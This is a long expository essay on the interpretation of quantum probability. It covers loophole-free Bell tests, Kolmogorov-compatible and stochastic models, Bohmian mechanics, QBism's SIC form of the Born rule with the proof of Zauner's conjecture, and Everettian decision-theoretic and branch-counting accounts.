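Stuart Freedman and John Clauser observed the first violation of a Bell inequality in 1972. Their experiment and its successors left loopholes, which *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* (2025) defines as classes of hidden-variable models that an experiment doesn't exclude. If the two detectors are too close together, a signal could coordinate their results. If they miss many particles, the recorded ones may be unrepresentative.

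Missing particles can greatly increase S. Suppose each pair carries fixed values that meet three of the four requirements for success, and Alice's detector registers nothing whenever she chooses the measurement involved in the fourth. If the unmet requirement varies at random from pair to pair, every recorded trial is a success and S is 4, even though her detector registers half of her particles.

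*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien et al., 2015) reports the first experiment to close both loopholes at once. The experiment used two electrons in diamonds 1,280 metres apart at Delft University of Technology. Each electron emitted a photon, which travelled through optical fibre to a third laboratory between the diamonds. A particular pattern of detections there showed that the electrons were in the singlet state, so the team knew which trials to count without looking at the electron measurements.

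Random number generators chose the measurements. The choices and measurements each took less than the 4.27 microseconds light needs to travel between the diamonds. About 6 in a billion attempts prepared the electrons, so the team obtained 245 trials in 220 hours. They found S = 2.42 ± 0.20, and 196 of the trials (80 percent) were successes.

The p-value was 0.039, allowing for the devices' behavior to depend on earlier trials. This was modest evidence by itself, but *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) notes that two other groups found violations with photons less than three months later. The Delft team also repeated its own experiment.

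Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023), in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, obtained much stronger statistical evidence. They built two superconducting circuits, each behaving like a particle with two possible results, and connected them with a 30-metre aluminium tube cooled to near absolute zero. Each trial took 107.4 nanoseconds, about 2 nanoseconds less than light would have needed to carry one side's choice to the other. They counted all 1,048,576 trials and found S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁸. This corresponds to success in about 75.9 percent of trials, a smaller violation than in Delft.

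*Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026) reports S = 2.583 ± 0.002 from about 1.9 million photon pairs, but the experimenters discarded trials in which a detector didn't click. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the detected photons were a fair sample, which more data of the same kind couldn't confirm. *Violation of Bell Inequality with Time-Energy Entangled Photons* (2026) reports that S exceeded 2 by 4.3 standard deviations over 10.2 kilometres of open air, despite strong turbulence.

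### Which assumption fails

Alice and Bob can measure only two of the four quantities in each trial. They therefore estimate the four correlations from four separate sets of trials, much like the separate samples of balls. For the CHSH inequality to apply to these estimates, three assumptions must hold:

- **A single distribution:** one joint distribution covers all four values, including the two that nobody measures.
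- **Locality:** the choice and result on one side don't affect the result on the other.
- **Independence from the settings:** the distribution is the same whichever measurements Alice and Bob choose.

The experiments show that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one.

People who reject a single distribution can still keep Kolmogorov's axioms for the results themselves. Each of the million trials with superconducting circuits produced one of 16 combinations of two measurement choices and two results. The frequencies of these combinations are proportions of a finite number of trials, so they automatically satisfy the finite version of the axioms. The contradiction appears only when one also assigns values to measurements that didn't take place. Abramsky describes quantum data as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent". *Is Quantum Mechanics Compatible with an Entirely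 Deterministic Universe?* likewise argues that quantum mechanics doesn't violate the inequalities that follow from Kolmogorov's theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the operational reply to Putnam from logic to probability. Quantum theory has fewer joint events than a classical theory would, so its probabilities must satisfy fewer constraints, and nobody needs to revise the concept of probability.

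This view doesn't by itself give a local explanation of the correlations, because replacing fixed results with probabilities is not enough. The particles might carry only information from their source that makes some results more probable than others. But if the probabilities on each side depended only on this information and that side's own measurement, and the information didn't depend on the choice of measurements, one could construct a joint distribution, and the CHSH inequality, which the experiments violate, would hold.

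If we reject locality, we can keep both of the other assumptions about probability. In the comments on *Classical probability does not apply to quantum systems (causal inference edition)*, one reader wrote that the statistics of entangled particles, such as the two electrons in the singlet state, are inconsistent with Kolmogorov's axioms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that the de Broglie–Bohm theory reproduces the quantum predictions with ordinary probabilities. The reader explained that the claim had assumed locality, which the theory rejects. Both were right about the mathematics, but Maudlin was addressing the axioms alone, without the reader's added assumption of locality.

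Independence from the settings is difficult to test because something in the past could have influenced both the particles and the random number generators. Hensen and colleagues could exclude models in which the choices were fixed up to 690 nanoseconds before the equipment recorded them, but not models in which they were fixed earlier. Storz and colleagues point out that such an influence could be arbitrarily old, so no arrangement of the equipment in space and time can rule it out completely.

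In *On the applicability of Kolmogorov's theory of probability*, Reddiger (2026) challenges this assumption without appealing to the distant past. Kolmogorov tied each probability space to a fixed set of experimental conditions, and different detector settings are different conditions. Reddiger therefore thinks each pair of settings may need its own distribution, partly because the detectors may behave randomly, and denies that the experiments establish non-locality.

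Kolmogorov's axioms allow one probability space to hold all the results, but randomness in the detectors alone doesn't explain them. If each detector's behaviour depends only on its own setting and on what arrives from the source, the CHSH inequality still holds. To violate it, the distribution for the whole experiment has to depend on the two settings in combination. A physical theory would have to explain how that happens when Alice and Bob choose their settings independently and far apart.

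## Attempts to describe quantum phenomena with Kolmogorov's axioms

Like Reddiger, several researchers argue that quantum physics needs no new theory of probability, because measurements made under different conditions don't have to share a probability space. One can still describe them in a single space by treating the choice of measurement as a random event.

### Settings chosen by coin toss

Szabó (1995), in *Is quantum mechanics compatible with a deterministic universe?*, applies this idea to pairs of electrons in the singlet state, which always give opposite results when measured along the same axis. Alice measures one electron along axis a or a′, and Bob measures the other along b or b′. The axes a, a′ and b′ lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and b is the same axis as a′. If Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin to choose an axis, each of the four combinations of axes has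 probability 1/4.

Quantum theory gives the result "both up" a probability of 3/8 for axes 120 degrees apart and 0 for identical axes. Multiplying all such probabilities by 1/4 gives this table:

| Axes chosen | Both up | Both down | Only Alice's up | Only Bob's up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3/32 | 3/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| a and b′ | 3/32 | 3/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| a′ and b′ | 3/32 | 3/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
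| a′ and b | 0 | 0 | 4/32 | 4/32 |

The 16 entries are non-negative and sum to 1, so they define an ordinary probability space. The ratio formula then recovers the quantum probabilities. For example,

P(both up | a and b) = (3/32) / (1/4) = 3/8.

Szabó contrasts two ways of reading the 3/8. On the "property interpretation", it is the probability that the electrons have properties that guarantee these results whenever someone measures along a and b. On the "minimal interpretation", it is only the probability of getting the results, given that someone measures along a and b.

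The property interpretation leads to a contradiction. Suppose every pair of electrons carries a fixed result for each of the four measurements. Bob's result for b must then be the opposite of Alice's result for a′. Consider the three events "both up for a and b", "both up for a and b′" and "both up for a′ and b′". If the results for a and b′ are both up, exactly two of these events occur. If only one is up, at most one event occurs, and if neither is up, none does. The probabilities of the three events therefore add up to at most P(a up) + P(b′ up) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, but quantum theory gives a sum of 3/8 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 9/8.

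On the minimal interpretation, each of the three events has a probability of 3/32 in the table, for a total of 9/32. The limit is now 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, because Alice measures along a only half the time and Bob measures along b′ only half the time. The inequality holds, and nothing conflicts with Kolmogorov's axioms.

Szabó concludes that the experiments don't show quantum theory to be incompatible with a deterministic universe. That is correct, since a deterministic process could determine both the coin tosses and the results. But by Bell's theorem, the process would have to violate either locality or independence from the settings.

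### Does the construction explain anything?

An obvious objection is that the same construction works for any results. *Quantum Measurement Trees, I*, by the economist Peter Hammond, gives an example with three siblings who can get only two adjacent seats at a sports ground. Each wears red or blue. Xavier always wears the same colour as the sister sitting next to him, but when his twin sisters, Yvonne and Zoë, sit together, they wear different colours.

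No assignment of one colour to each sibling can satisfy all three rules, because if Xavier matched both sisters, they would match each other. But a single probability space can describe everything spectators see. Choosing a pair of siblings at random, and then one of the two permitted colour combinations, gives six outcomes with probability 1/6 each. The same method can fit every possible set of results, even a CHSH value of 4, which is higher than quantum theory allows, so it can't explain why experiments produce the results they do.

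The siblings can look at each other before deciding what to wear, which explains their behaviour. In the Bell tests in Delft, however, both measurements were complete before light could carry information about one side's setting to the other.

A defender can reply that the axioms are not meant to explain particular probabilities. A die's probabilities satisfy the axioms however it is loaded, and people look to physics to explain the loading. The construction fully refutes the narrower claim that quantum results violate the laws of probability.

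The reply does leave all the physics in the conditional probabilities. If Alice's coin favoured a nine times out of ten, most entries in the table would change, but the probability of "both up" given a and b would still be 3/8. Alice might also choose her axis deliberately, in which case a frequentist could deny that her choice has any probability. The denominator in the ratio formula would then be undefined, and one would have to treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Popper and Rényi did.

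Hammond's measurement trees, which have the same structure as economists' decision trees, separate the choice of experiment from its result. At the first node, something fixes the experimental context. At the second, a lottery produces the result, with ordinary probabilities that depend on the context. The double-slit experiment has three contexts (left slit open, right slit open, or both open), each with its own distribution of arrivals on the screen. Hammond leaves it to later papers to explore how well such trees describe quantum experiments in general.

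Hammond notes that his construction resembles the contextual models of Andrei Khrennikov, in which each experimental context has its own Kolmogorov space and a random choice of context can join the spaces into one. David Avis and colleagues built such a combined space in 2009. Hammond quotes their remark that using a single space for data from several contexts "is not a custom of probability theory".

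### Detectors that behave randomly

Reddiger also suggests a physical reason why the probabilities might depend on the settings. In what Reddiger calls a contextual Bell model, each trial involves three random quantities, one for the source and the particles and one for each detector. Their joint distribution may change when Alice or Bob changes a setting.

Reddiger illustrates this with an experiment from classical mechanics. A source randomly sends a mass of 1 unit to one of two detectors and a mass of 2 units to the other. Each detector places a second mass at rest in the path of the arriving one. The size of the second mass is random, with a distribution that depends on the detector's setting and on the arriving mass. The two masses collide and stick together, and the detector reports +1 or −1 depending on whether the combined mass reaches a certain speed. Changing the setting changes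 the distribution of the second mass, so Reddiger considers it unreasonable to assume in general that one distribution covers all settings.

Reddiger proves that randomness of this kind still can't violate the CHSH inequality. For a fixed contribution from the source, averaging Alice's result over the randomness in her detector gives a number between −1 and 1 for each of her settings, say A and A′. Bob's averages, B and B′, are calculated in the same way. If the detectors behave independently once the source's contribution is fixed, the average of the product of Alice's and Bob's results is the product of their averages. The usual derivation of the CHSH inequality then works with these averages in place of fixed results, so the CHSH sum can't exceed 2. Averaging over the source's contribution can't raise it above 2 either. Richard Gill and Justo Lambare had already proved this for detectors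 whose randomness is also independent of what arrives from the source.

A violation therefore requires a correlation between the detectors that the source doesn't account for. Reddiger constructs an example from probabilities proposed by Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich. Two detectors each have a switch and a light. Each light is equally likely to be red or green, whatever the switch positions. The lights are always the same colour unless both switches are on, in which case they are always different colours. Three of the correlations are +1 and the fourth is −1, so the CHSH value is 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4.

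This example meets a condition that Reddiger calls strong locality. Alice's result must depend only on her setting and two random quantities, one belonging to her detector and the other to the source. The joint distribution of these two quantities must not change with Bob's setting, and the same must hold with Alice and Bob exchanged.

The condition is weaker than its name suggests. Any table of results without signalling can satisfy it, because we can hold the source's quantity constant and let each detector's random quantity be its result. The example shows that the absence of signalling doesn't guarantee the CHSH inequality, as Popescu and Rohrlich's probabilities had already shown. The example doesn't show how the two lights could be coordinated without an influence between them.

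Gill and Lambare raised a similar objection to earlier models with correlated detectors, complaining in a passage Reddiger quotes of "transferring the violation of local causality" from the results to the instruments. Reddiger replies that nobody has proved that correlated detectors always need non-local interactions. In quantum theory, particles that interact usually become correlated, so Reddiger thinks the interactions between the particles and the detectors might produce the required correlation.

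That seems unlikely to be enough. If the detectors are correlated because of something in their shared past, one can count it as part of the source's contribution. Reddiger's theorem then rules out a violation, provided that the past didn't also influence the settings. Reddiger acknowledges that a physically motivated example with only local interactions "remains to be found".

### Particles with definite positions

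Maudlin cited the de Broglie–Bohm theory, also called Bohmian mechanics, as an example of ordinary probabilities without locality. *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026) notes that David Bohm showed in 1952 that hidden variables could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. In Bohm's theory, every particle has a definite position at all times, and the quantum state determines how the particles move. Only their starting positions are uncertain. These have a classical probability distribution given by the squared amplitudes of the quantum state, and the law of motion keeps the distribution of positions consistent with the Born rule. In the double-slit experiment, each particle goes through one slit, but a wave that goes through both guides its path to the screen.

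Positions have a joint distribution in this theory, but the results of all possible spin measurements don't need one. As John Bell explained in a remark that Reddiger quotes, the result of a spin measurement depends on the particle's initial position and on the strength and geometry of the magnetic field. The measurement doesn't reveal a value that the particle already had. The theory can therefore avoid the contradiction in the Kochen–Specker theorem, which assumes that each quantity has a fixed value in every context. When two particles are entangled, the motion of one depends on the other's position at the same moment, however far apart they are, and this is how the theory violates the CHSH inequality.

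### Processes that cannot be divided

Jacob Barandes also assumes that quantum systems have definite configurations, such as arrangements of particles, but in this theory they change randomly. *The Stochastic-Quantum Correspondence* (Barandes, 2023) treats the quantum state as a tool for calculation, not as a physical wave. The theory's laws give the probabilities of later configurations given an earlier one. In general, though, one can't calculate the probabilities for a long transition by splitting it into two shorter ones and combining their probabilities.

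The simplest case is a system with two states, 1 and 2, for which the probability of being in the starting state after a time t is cos² ωt, where ω sets the speed of the process. Take ωt = 45° as the halfway point and ωt = 90° as the end:

| Starting state | In state 1 halfway | In state 2 halfway | In state 1 at the end | In state 2 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

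Suppose the system starts in state 1. In the first half of the process, either starting state leads to state 1 or state 2 with probability 1/2 each. If the second half worked the same way, the probability of ending in state 2 would be 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, but the table gives 1. This looks like a failure of the law of total probability, and the numbers are the same as for detector D1 in the interferometer.

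The law actually says that

P(ends in 2 | starts in 1) = P(1 halfway | starts in 1) × P(ends in 2 | 1 halfway and starts in 1) + P(2 halfway | starts in 1) × P(ends in 2 | 2 halfway and starts in 1).

The result is 1 if both conditional probabilities for the second half are 1, since 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1. For a system that starts in state 2, the corresponding probabilities are 0. The calculation that gave 1/2 was wrong because it left out the starting state. No rule based only on the halfway state could give the right answers, because both starting states lead to the same halfway probabilities but to opposite final states.

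Barandes calls a process like this indivisible and shows that interference is the difference between the actual probability and the one obtained by dividing the process. Here the difference is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. On this account, a particle in the double-slit experiment goes through one slit, and the interference pattern doesn't show that it is a wave.

An interaction with the environment can make a process divisible at a particular moment. If something records the system's state at the halfway point, the starting state no longer matters, and the probability of ending in state 2 falls to 1/2. Barandes calls this a division event. It explains why a detector that records a photon's path destroys the interference.

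An indivisible process has ordinary probabilities, but fewer than usual. Barandes (2025), in *Quantum Systems as Indivisible Stochastic Processes*, explains that a textbook process has a conditional probability for every sequence of earlier configurations. The laws of an indivisible process specify only some of the conditional probabilities that depend on a single earlier time.

In the two-state example, the law of total probability determined the missing values because the final state was certain. If the process stops at ωt = 67.5° instead, a system that started in state 1 has a probability of about 0.854 of being in state 2. The probabilities of ending in state 2 given each of the two halfway states then only have to average 0.854. Both could be 0.854, or one could be 1 and the other 0.707. *A Deflationary Account of Quantum Theory and its Implications for the Complex Numbers* (Barandes,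 2026) therefore describes an indivisible process as a class of processes that agree on the specified probabilities and differ on the rest.

Barandes also uses this idea to explain why the quantum state is useful. In Newtonian mechanics, a ball's present position and velocity together determine where it will be a second later, given the forces on it. Including the velocity removes the need to know where the ball was before. Barandes thinks the quantum state does something similar for a process that depends on its past, and that it needs complex numbers to do so.

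Indivisible processes also reproduce the quantum predictions for entangled particles, so they don't avoid Bell's theorem.

### Memory and measurement

In *On the emergence of quantum mechanics from stochastic processes*, Doukas (2026) finds that Barandes's original construction of the correspondence limits which quantum states a system can reach, and removes the restriction. Doukas also proves that, for any quantum evolution of a finite system from a fixed starting time, there is a complete stochastic process with the same configurations and the right probabilities. An ordinary probability space can therefore describe the system's entire history.

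Doukas notes that the process isn't unique, which makes this result weaker than it may seem. One could choose the system's state at each later moment independently, using only the starting state and the quantum probabilities for that moment. The resulting process would agree with the two-state table, but the system would jump between states with no connection between one moment and the next. As with the coin-tossed settings, we can't infer what the system is doing from the existence of a Kolmogorov space.

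Doukas does show that some of these processes must have memory. In the two-state example, the halfway state gives no information about the starting state, but the final state reveals it completely. The system's configuration halfway therefore can't contain everything that affects its future. Doukas proves that whenever different starting points become easier to distinguish again, no process without memory can reproduce the probabilities using the same configurations.

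A table of transition probabilities also omits information about phase. Doukas (2026), in *Phase information and measurement in the Stochastic-Quantum correspondence*, compares rotations of an electron's spin about two horizontal axes, x and y. If the electron's configurations are "up" and "down", a quarter turn about either axis gives a 50 percent chance of "up" from either starting configuration. If a quarter turn about y follows, an electron that first turned about y is certain to end in the opposite configuration from the one it started in, while one that first turned about x still has a 50 percent chance of being "up".

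Doukas argues that, in the stochastic description, the missing information lies in the probabilities of what the system would do next, given its history and the operation that follows. By trying enough different operations on systems prepared in the same way, one could reconstruct the whole quantum state from the probabilities of configurations. But the description then becomes a family of processes, one for each choice of the operation that follows. The experimental context, which Szabó included among the outcomes, therefore reappears as a label on the processes.

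This approach can separate learning a system's state from measuring it. If the two-state system starts in state 1, conditioning on its being in state 2 halfway leaves the probability of ending in state 2 at 1, because conditioning is only a calculation. A device that physically records the halfway state lowers this probability to 1/2. The quantum probabilities don't guarantee that the device records the system's actual state, so the accuracy of its records is a further assumption. Doukas proves that a process with accurate records always exists, but other processes with the same quantum probabilities may have inaccurate records.

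## What quantum probabilities are probabilities of

A photon polarised at 30 degrees to a filter's axis has a probability of 3/4 of passing through. Physicists agree on this number and on the Born rule that produces it, but disagree about what the number measures. It could be someone's confidence that the photon will pass, the share of such photons that pass, this particular photon's tendency to pass, or the share of parallel worlds in which it passes.

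In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 researchers, 36 percent preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, the textbook tradition that goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. Another 17 percent preferred views on which the quantum state represents information, and 15 percent preferred many worlds. The Copenhagen interpretation doesn't settle what quantum probabilities are probabilities of, since physicists have combined it with several views of probability.

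### Quantum states as personal credences

QBism, originally "Quantum Bayesianism", applies Bruno de Finetti's view of probability to quantum theory. On this view, a quantum state summarises one person's degrees of belief about what they will experience if they act on a system in various ways. Two people can therefore assign different states to the same electron without either being wrong about a fact. In *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, Fuchs and Stacey (2025) recall an objection that the ground state of hydrogen between the galaxies could hardly be anyone's degree of belief. They reply that it is a degree of belief, however many people share it.

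On this view, even a probability of 1 is only a very firm belief. Someone who assigns an electron the state "up" should be certain that a vertical measurement will give "up", but this certainty doesn't prevent the result "down". Fuchs and Stacey also reject Edwin Jaynes's objective Bayesianism. They think people can never list everything that bears on their opinions, so there is no complete body of information to determine the right credence.

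If states are personal, the Born rule can't be a law about how electrons behave. QBists treat it as a norm for relating credences about different measurements. Suppose Alice is 90 percent confident that an electron would give "up" if she measured its spin along the x axis, and equally confident of "up" along the y and z axes. She can make only one of these measurements on the undisturbed electron, and her credences about each measurement satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms.

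Counting "up" as +1 and "down" as −1, she expects an average result of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 along each axis. In quantum theory, these three averages determine the average along every other axis. For the axis that makes equal angles with x, y and z, it would be

(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8)/√3 ≈ 1.39,

which corresponds to a probability of about 1.19 for "up". No quantum state fits Alice's credences. The squares of the three averages can add up to at most 1, and two averages of 0.8 already give 1.28, so she has to change at least two of her credences. The Born rule doesn't determine which ones, or by how much. If she wants to be equally confident about all three axes, she can be at most about 79 percent confident.

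QBists can also explain Bell experiments without an influence between distant laboratories. They hold that a measurement result is an experience of the person who makes the measurement. Alice's probabilities concern only her own experiences, including what she will later hear from Bob, and she assigns no values to measurements that nobody made.

### The Born rule without quantum states

With a suitable reference measurement, QBists can write the Born rule using only probabilities. In a Hilbert space of dimension d, this measurement has d² possible results. Each result Rᵢ corresponds to the effect Πᵢ/d, where Πᵢ projects onto a single state vector, and leaves the system in that state. The measurement is symmetric if Tr(ΠᵢΠₖ) = 1/(d + 1) whenever i ≠ k. Physicists call such a measurement a SIC, for "symmetric informationally complete", where "informationally complete" means that the probabilities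 of its results determine the quantum state.

To see how, write the density operator W as a weighted sum of the projections:

W = c₁Π₁ + c₂Π₂ + …

This is always possible, because specifying W takes d² real numbers and the d² projections are independent of one another. Each projection has trace 1 and so does W, so the weights sum to 1. The Born rule then gives

P(Rᵢ) = Tr(WΠᵢ)/d = [cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)/(d + 1)]/d.

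The first term in the brackets comes from Πᵢ and the second from all the other projections. Solving for the weight gives cᵢ = (d + 1)P(Rᵢ) − 1/d.

Now let A be a possible result of any other measurement. After the reference result Rᵢ, its probability is P(A | Rᵢ) = Tr(ΠᵢA). Substituting the weighted sum into Tr(WA) gives

P(A) = Σᵢ [(d + 1)P(Rᵢ) − 1/d] P(A | Rᵢ),

where Σᵢ means the sum over all d² reference results. Here P(A) is the probability of A when nobody makes the reference measurement. If someone does make it first, the law of total probability applies:

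P(A after R) = Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) P(A | Rᵢ).

For an electron, d is 2, and the four reference results can correspond to "up" along the directions from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. Suppose the electron's state is "down" along the first direction, and A is the result "down" along the same direction.

| Reference result | P(Rᵢ) | Weight, 3P(Rᵢ) − 1/2 | Probability of A given Rᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
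| First | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Each of the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Without the reference measurement, the probability of A is 3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1. With it, the probability is 3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/3. When A is a projection onto a single state vector, the relation between the two experiments simplifies to

P(A) = (d + 1) P(A after R) − 1,

which in this case is 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1. Fuchs and Stacey therefore regard the Born rule as an addition to probability theory that contradicts none of it. To expect the two answers to agree would be to repeat the faulty substitution from the interferometer, treating two different experiments as one.

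One of the weights in the table is negative, which is allowed because the weights aren't probabilities. But Tokuo (2026) notes in *QBism Logic* that negative weights mean only some credences about the reference results are admissible. If Alice were certain of the first result, the weights would be 5/2, −1/2, −1/2 and −1/2, and "up" along the first direction would have probability 5/2 − 3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 2. The highest admissible credence in any one reference result is 1/d, or 1/2 for an electron.

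*Redesigning Quantum Theory* (Weiss, 2026) shows that rules of the same form as this formula are common among other possible theories, and can hold even where a classical explanation is available. On Weiss's account, quantum theory differs from the other theories in the particular set of credences about reference results that it permits.

### Zauner's conjecture

This version of the Born rule requires a symmetric reference measurement for each dimension. Gerhard Zauner conjectured in 1999 that one exists in every dimension, although the equations that define them outnumber the unknowns, by 4,950 to 1,800 in ten dimensions. Before the general proof, Fuchs and Stacey cited known solutions for every dimension from 2 to 196 and for scattered dimensions up to 45,372.

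The proof came in the autumn of 2026. Marcus Appleby, Steven Flammia and Gene Kopp had already shown that Zauner's conjecture would follow from two others. One was the "twisted convolution identity", which relates certain special numbers. *Real quadratic fields and finite quantum dilogarithms I* (Radchenko and Wheeler, 2026) proved its main case, and *The twisted convolution identity and ghost r-SICs from finite quantum dilogarithms* (Appleby, Flammia and Kopp, 2026) extended the proof to all the cases needed.

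The identity guarantees that "ghost" SICs exist. These are sets of matrices that satisfy equations like those for a SIC but can't represent measurement results because they aren't Hermitian. To turn a ghost into a genuine SIC, mathematicians apply a transformation that replaces one square root with its negative and changes the related numbers to match. In four dimensions, for example, √5 becomes −√5. The second conjecture, proposed by the mathematician Harold Stark, includes the claim that a transformation with the right effects exists.

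Radchenko and Wheeler supplied this last step in *Stark units for real quadratic fields and reciprocity laws*, dated 4 October. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes their statement that language models generated the arguments, which they then checked and edited. They began this work after Imran Zaidi, an independent researcher, sent them an AI-assisted proof of some of the missing parts. They add that much of their proof relies on ad hoc tricks and that a more conceptual understanding is still lacking. Van Loo and Oggier (2026), in *Real Fiducial Vectors Only Exist in Dimensions d ≡ 3 (mod 4)*, explain that these results together prove Zauner's conjecture.

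QBists can now use the formula in every finite dimension. Their view of probability never depended on the formula, because less symmetric reference measurements were already known to exist in all dimensions, and these give a more complicated version of the rule.

### Unknown quantum states

Experimenters often measure many electrons from the same source to find out their unknown quantum state. For a QBist, an unknown state is a contradiction in terms, because a state consists of somebody's credences. In 2002, Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack used a quantum version of de Finetti's representation theorem to explain what the experimenters are doing.

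Let Wₙ be the density operator that Alice assigns to n electrons. Her assignment is exchangeable if swapping electrons never changes Wₙ and she could always add another electron to the series on the same terms. The theorem then gives exactly one probability distribution Q over density operators ρ for a single electron, such that

Wₙ = ∫ ρ ⊗ ρ ⊗ … ⊗ ρ dQ(ρ).

The product ρ ⊗ ρ ⊗ … ⊗ ρ describes n independent electrons, each in the state ρ. Alice's credences are therefore the same as those of someone who thinks every electron is in the same state but doesn't know what that state is.

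A reference measurement links this theorem to de Finetti's original. If Alice imagines making this measurement on every electron, her credences about the results are exchangeable in the ordinary sense. The original theorem then gives a distribution over possible sets of probabilities for those results, and each set that quantum theory permits corresponds to one density operator.

Suppose Alice's Q gives probability 1/2 to the state "up" and 1/2 to the state "right", which is certain to give "right" on a horizontal measurement. Her initial credence that a horizontal measurement would give "right" is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. She measures the first electron vertically and gets "up", which has probability 1 for the "up" state and 1/2 for the "right" state. By Bayes's theorem, her probability for the "up" state rises to 2/3. Her credence that the next electron would give "right" on a horizontal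 measurement falls to 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, so she has learned about a horizontal measurement from the result of a vertical one.

The formula can fail without the condition about adding electrons. Two electrons in the singlet state are exchangeable, and they always give opposite results when measured along the same axis. The formula can't describe them, because two independent electrons with the same state won't always do that. Alice also couldn't add a third electron and keep them all exchangeable, because every pair would have to give opposite results, and at least two of three "up" or "down" results must agree.

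The quantum theorem has the same limits as the original, because Alice still has to judge the electrons exchangeable without appealing to a state they really share.

### The authority of the norm

QBists still have to explain why anyone should follow the Born rule. An ordinary Dutch book argument isn't enough. If Alice is 90 percent confident of "up" along each of three axes, she can test only one of these credences on a given electron, and her bets on the other two are called off, so logic alone doesn't guarantee that she will lose money. Fuchs and Schack call the rule an "empirically extended" form of coherence because it depends on what the world is like as well as on logic.

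The philosopher David Glick defends this position by arguing that a theory of how people should act needs a different kind of support from one that describes the world. In Glick's view, such a theory needs objective constraints, which apply to anyone in a world relevantly similar to ours, and reasons to obey them. Glick argues that demanding that QBism also provide a mechanism behind quantum events would beg the question. Glick concedes that QBists can say very little about which feature of our world makes the Born rule the right one, and accepts the rule as a brute fact.

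Wiltsche (2026), in *The Limit and Its Ground*, objects that this leaves the rule's authority unexplained. To say which worlds are relevantly similar to ours, one has to describe ours, and QBists don't think quantum theory does that. Glick suggests that the similar worlds are those where quantum theory is a good guide, but that is the fact that needs explaining. Wiltsche's own solution draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and links the rule to the conditions under which a world can appear to anyone. It is hard to see how this fits with the QBists' claim that physicists learned the rule from experiments.

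The most natural reason to follow the Born rule is that people who follow it have predicted results successfully. A QBist can accept this reason, because past results can shape a person's expectations. But a frequentist, or someone who believes in chance, can add that the rule works because it gives the correct frequencies or chances. Fuchs and Stacey reject such explanations as a "hidden hand" behind events. Glick's reply therefore makes QBism consistent but leaves the Born rule's success unexplained.

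### Betting on many worlds

In Hugh Everett's 1957 interpretation, the quantum state is real and measurements never select a single result. A photon that meets a filter passes through in one branch of the world and is blocked in another, and the experimenter splits too. If both results are certain, it isn't obvious what a probability of 3/4 could mean.

In 1999, David Deutsch proposed an answer based on rational decisions, which David Wallace later developed in detail. Suppose the photon is polarised at 45 degrees to the filter, so that both branches have an amplitude of 1/√2. One game pays Alice $1 in the branch where the photon passes, and another pays her $1 in the branch where it doesn't. If someone then erases all record of what the photon did, both games end in the same quantum state, with two branches of equal amplitude: Alice has $1 in one and nothing in the other. If she cares only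 about the money, she should value the games equally. Playing both would give her $1 in every branch, so each is worth $0.50.

For a photon at 30 degrees, the squared amplitudes are 3/4 for passing and 1/4 for not passing. An extra device can split the passing branch into three branches, each with a squared amplitude of 1/4. Alice now has $1 in three of four equal branches, so the game is worth $0.75. Since the device's results don't affect what she receives, she should have valued the game at $0.75 without it.

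David Baker and other critics consider this circular. Everettians use decoherence, the process in which a system's surroundings suppress interference between its alternatives, to identify branches. Some interference always remains, and Everettians ignore it because its amplitude is tiny. The critics say this already treats small amplitudes as improbable. Wallace replies that quantum dynamics preserves the distance between state vectors, so a slight difference in the state stays slight, and that this is a fact about physics, not probability. His reply justifies the approximation mathematically, but one can still ask why this distance should matter to the people in the branches.

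A different objection is that Alice could count branches, in which case she would value the 30-degree game at $0.50 before the extra device operates and at $0.75 afterwards. Wallace answers that decoherence has no sharp boundaries, so there is no definite number of branches, and that her valuation shouldn't depend on an event that doesn't affect her winnings. This is a good argument against naive counting, but the philosopher David Albert points out that rules for betting don't explain why past experimenters found frequencies close to 3/4.

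Some Everettians expect QBists to join them, since Deutsch and Wallace also describe probability in terms of a rational person's decisions. Fuchs and Stacey refuse because Everett's theory needs a real quantum state that changes objectively. They use the reference measurement to rewrite the rule for that change as a set of conditional probabilities, which they consider as personal as any others.

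### Counting equal branches

Simon Saunders has revived branch counting in a form that agrees with the Born rule. He divides the quantum state into decohering parts with equal squared amplitudes and defines the probability of a result as the share of parts in which it occurs. For the photon at 30 degrees, the state could be divided into 400 parts, with the photon passing in 300 of them. At 20 degrees, the Born probability is about 0.883, so the photon would pass in 883 of 1,000 parts, apart from a small remainder.

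Saunders calls this finite frequentism, because it uses a finite number of parts and, on Everett's view, all of them exist. It avoids one of the worst problems of the classical version, in which the probability of heads for a coin tossed once is either 0 or 1. A single quantum measurement produces many parts, so an outcome can have a probability of 3/4.

The obvious objection is that choosing parts with equal *squared* amplitudes already assumes the Born rule. Saunders compares his method with Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical mechanics, which divides a gas's possible states into regions of equal volume. The number of parts is arbitrary, but the proportions hardly depend on it.

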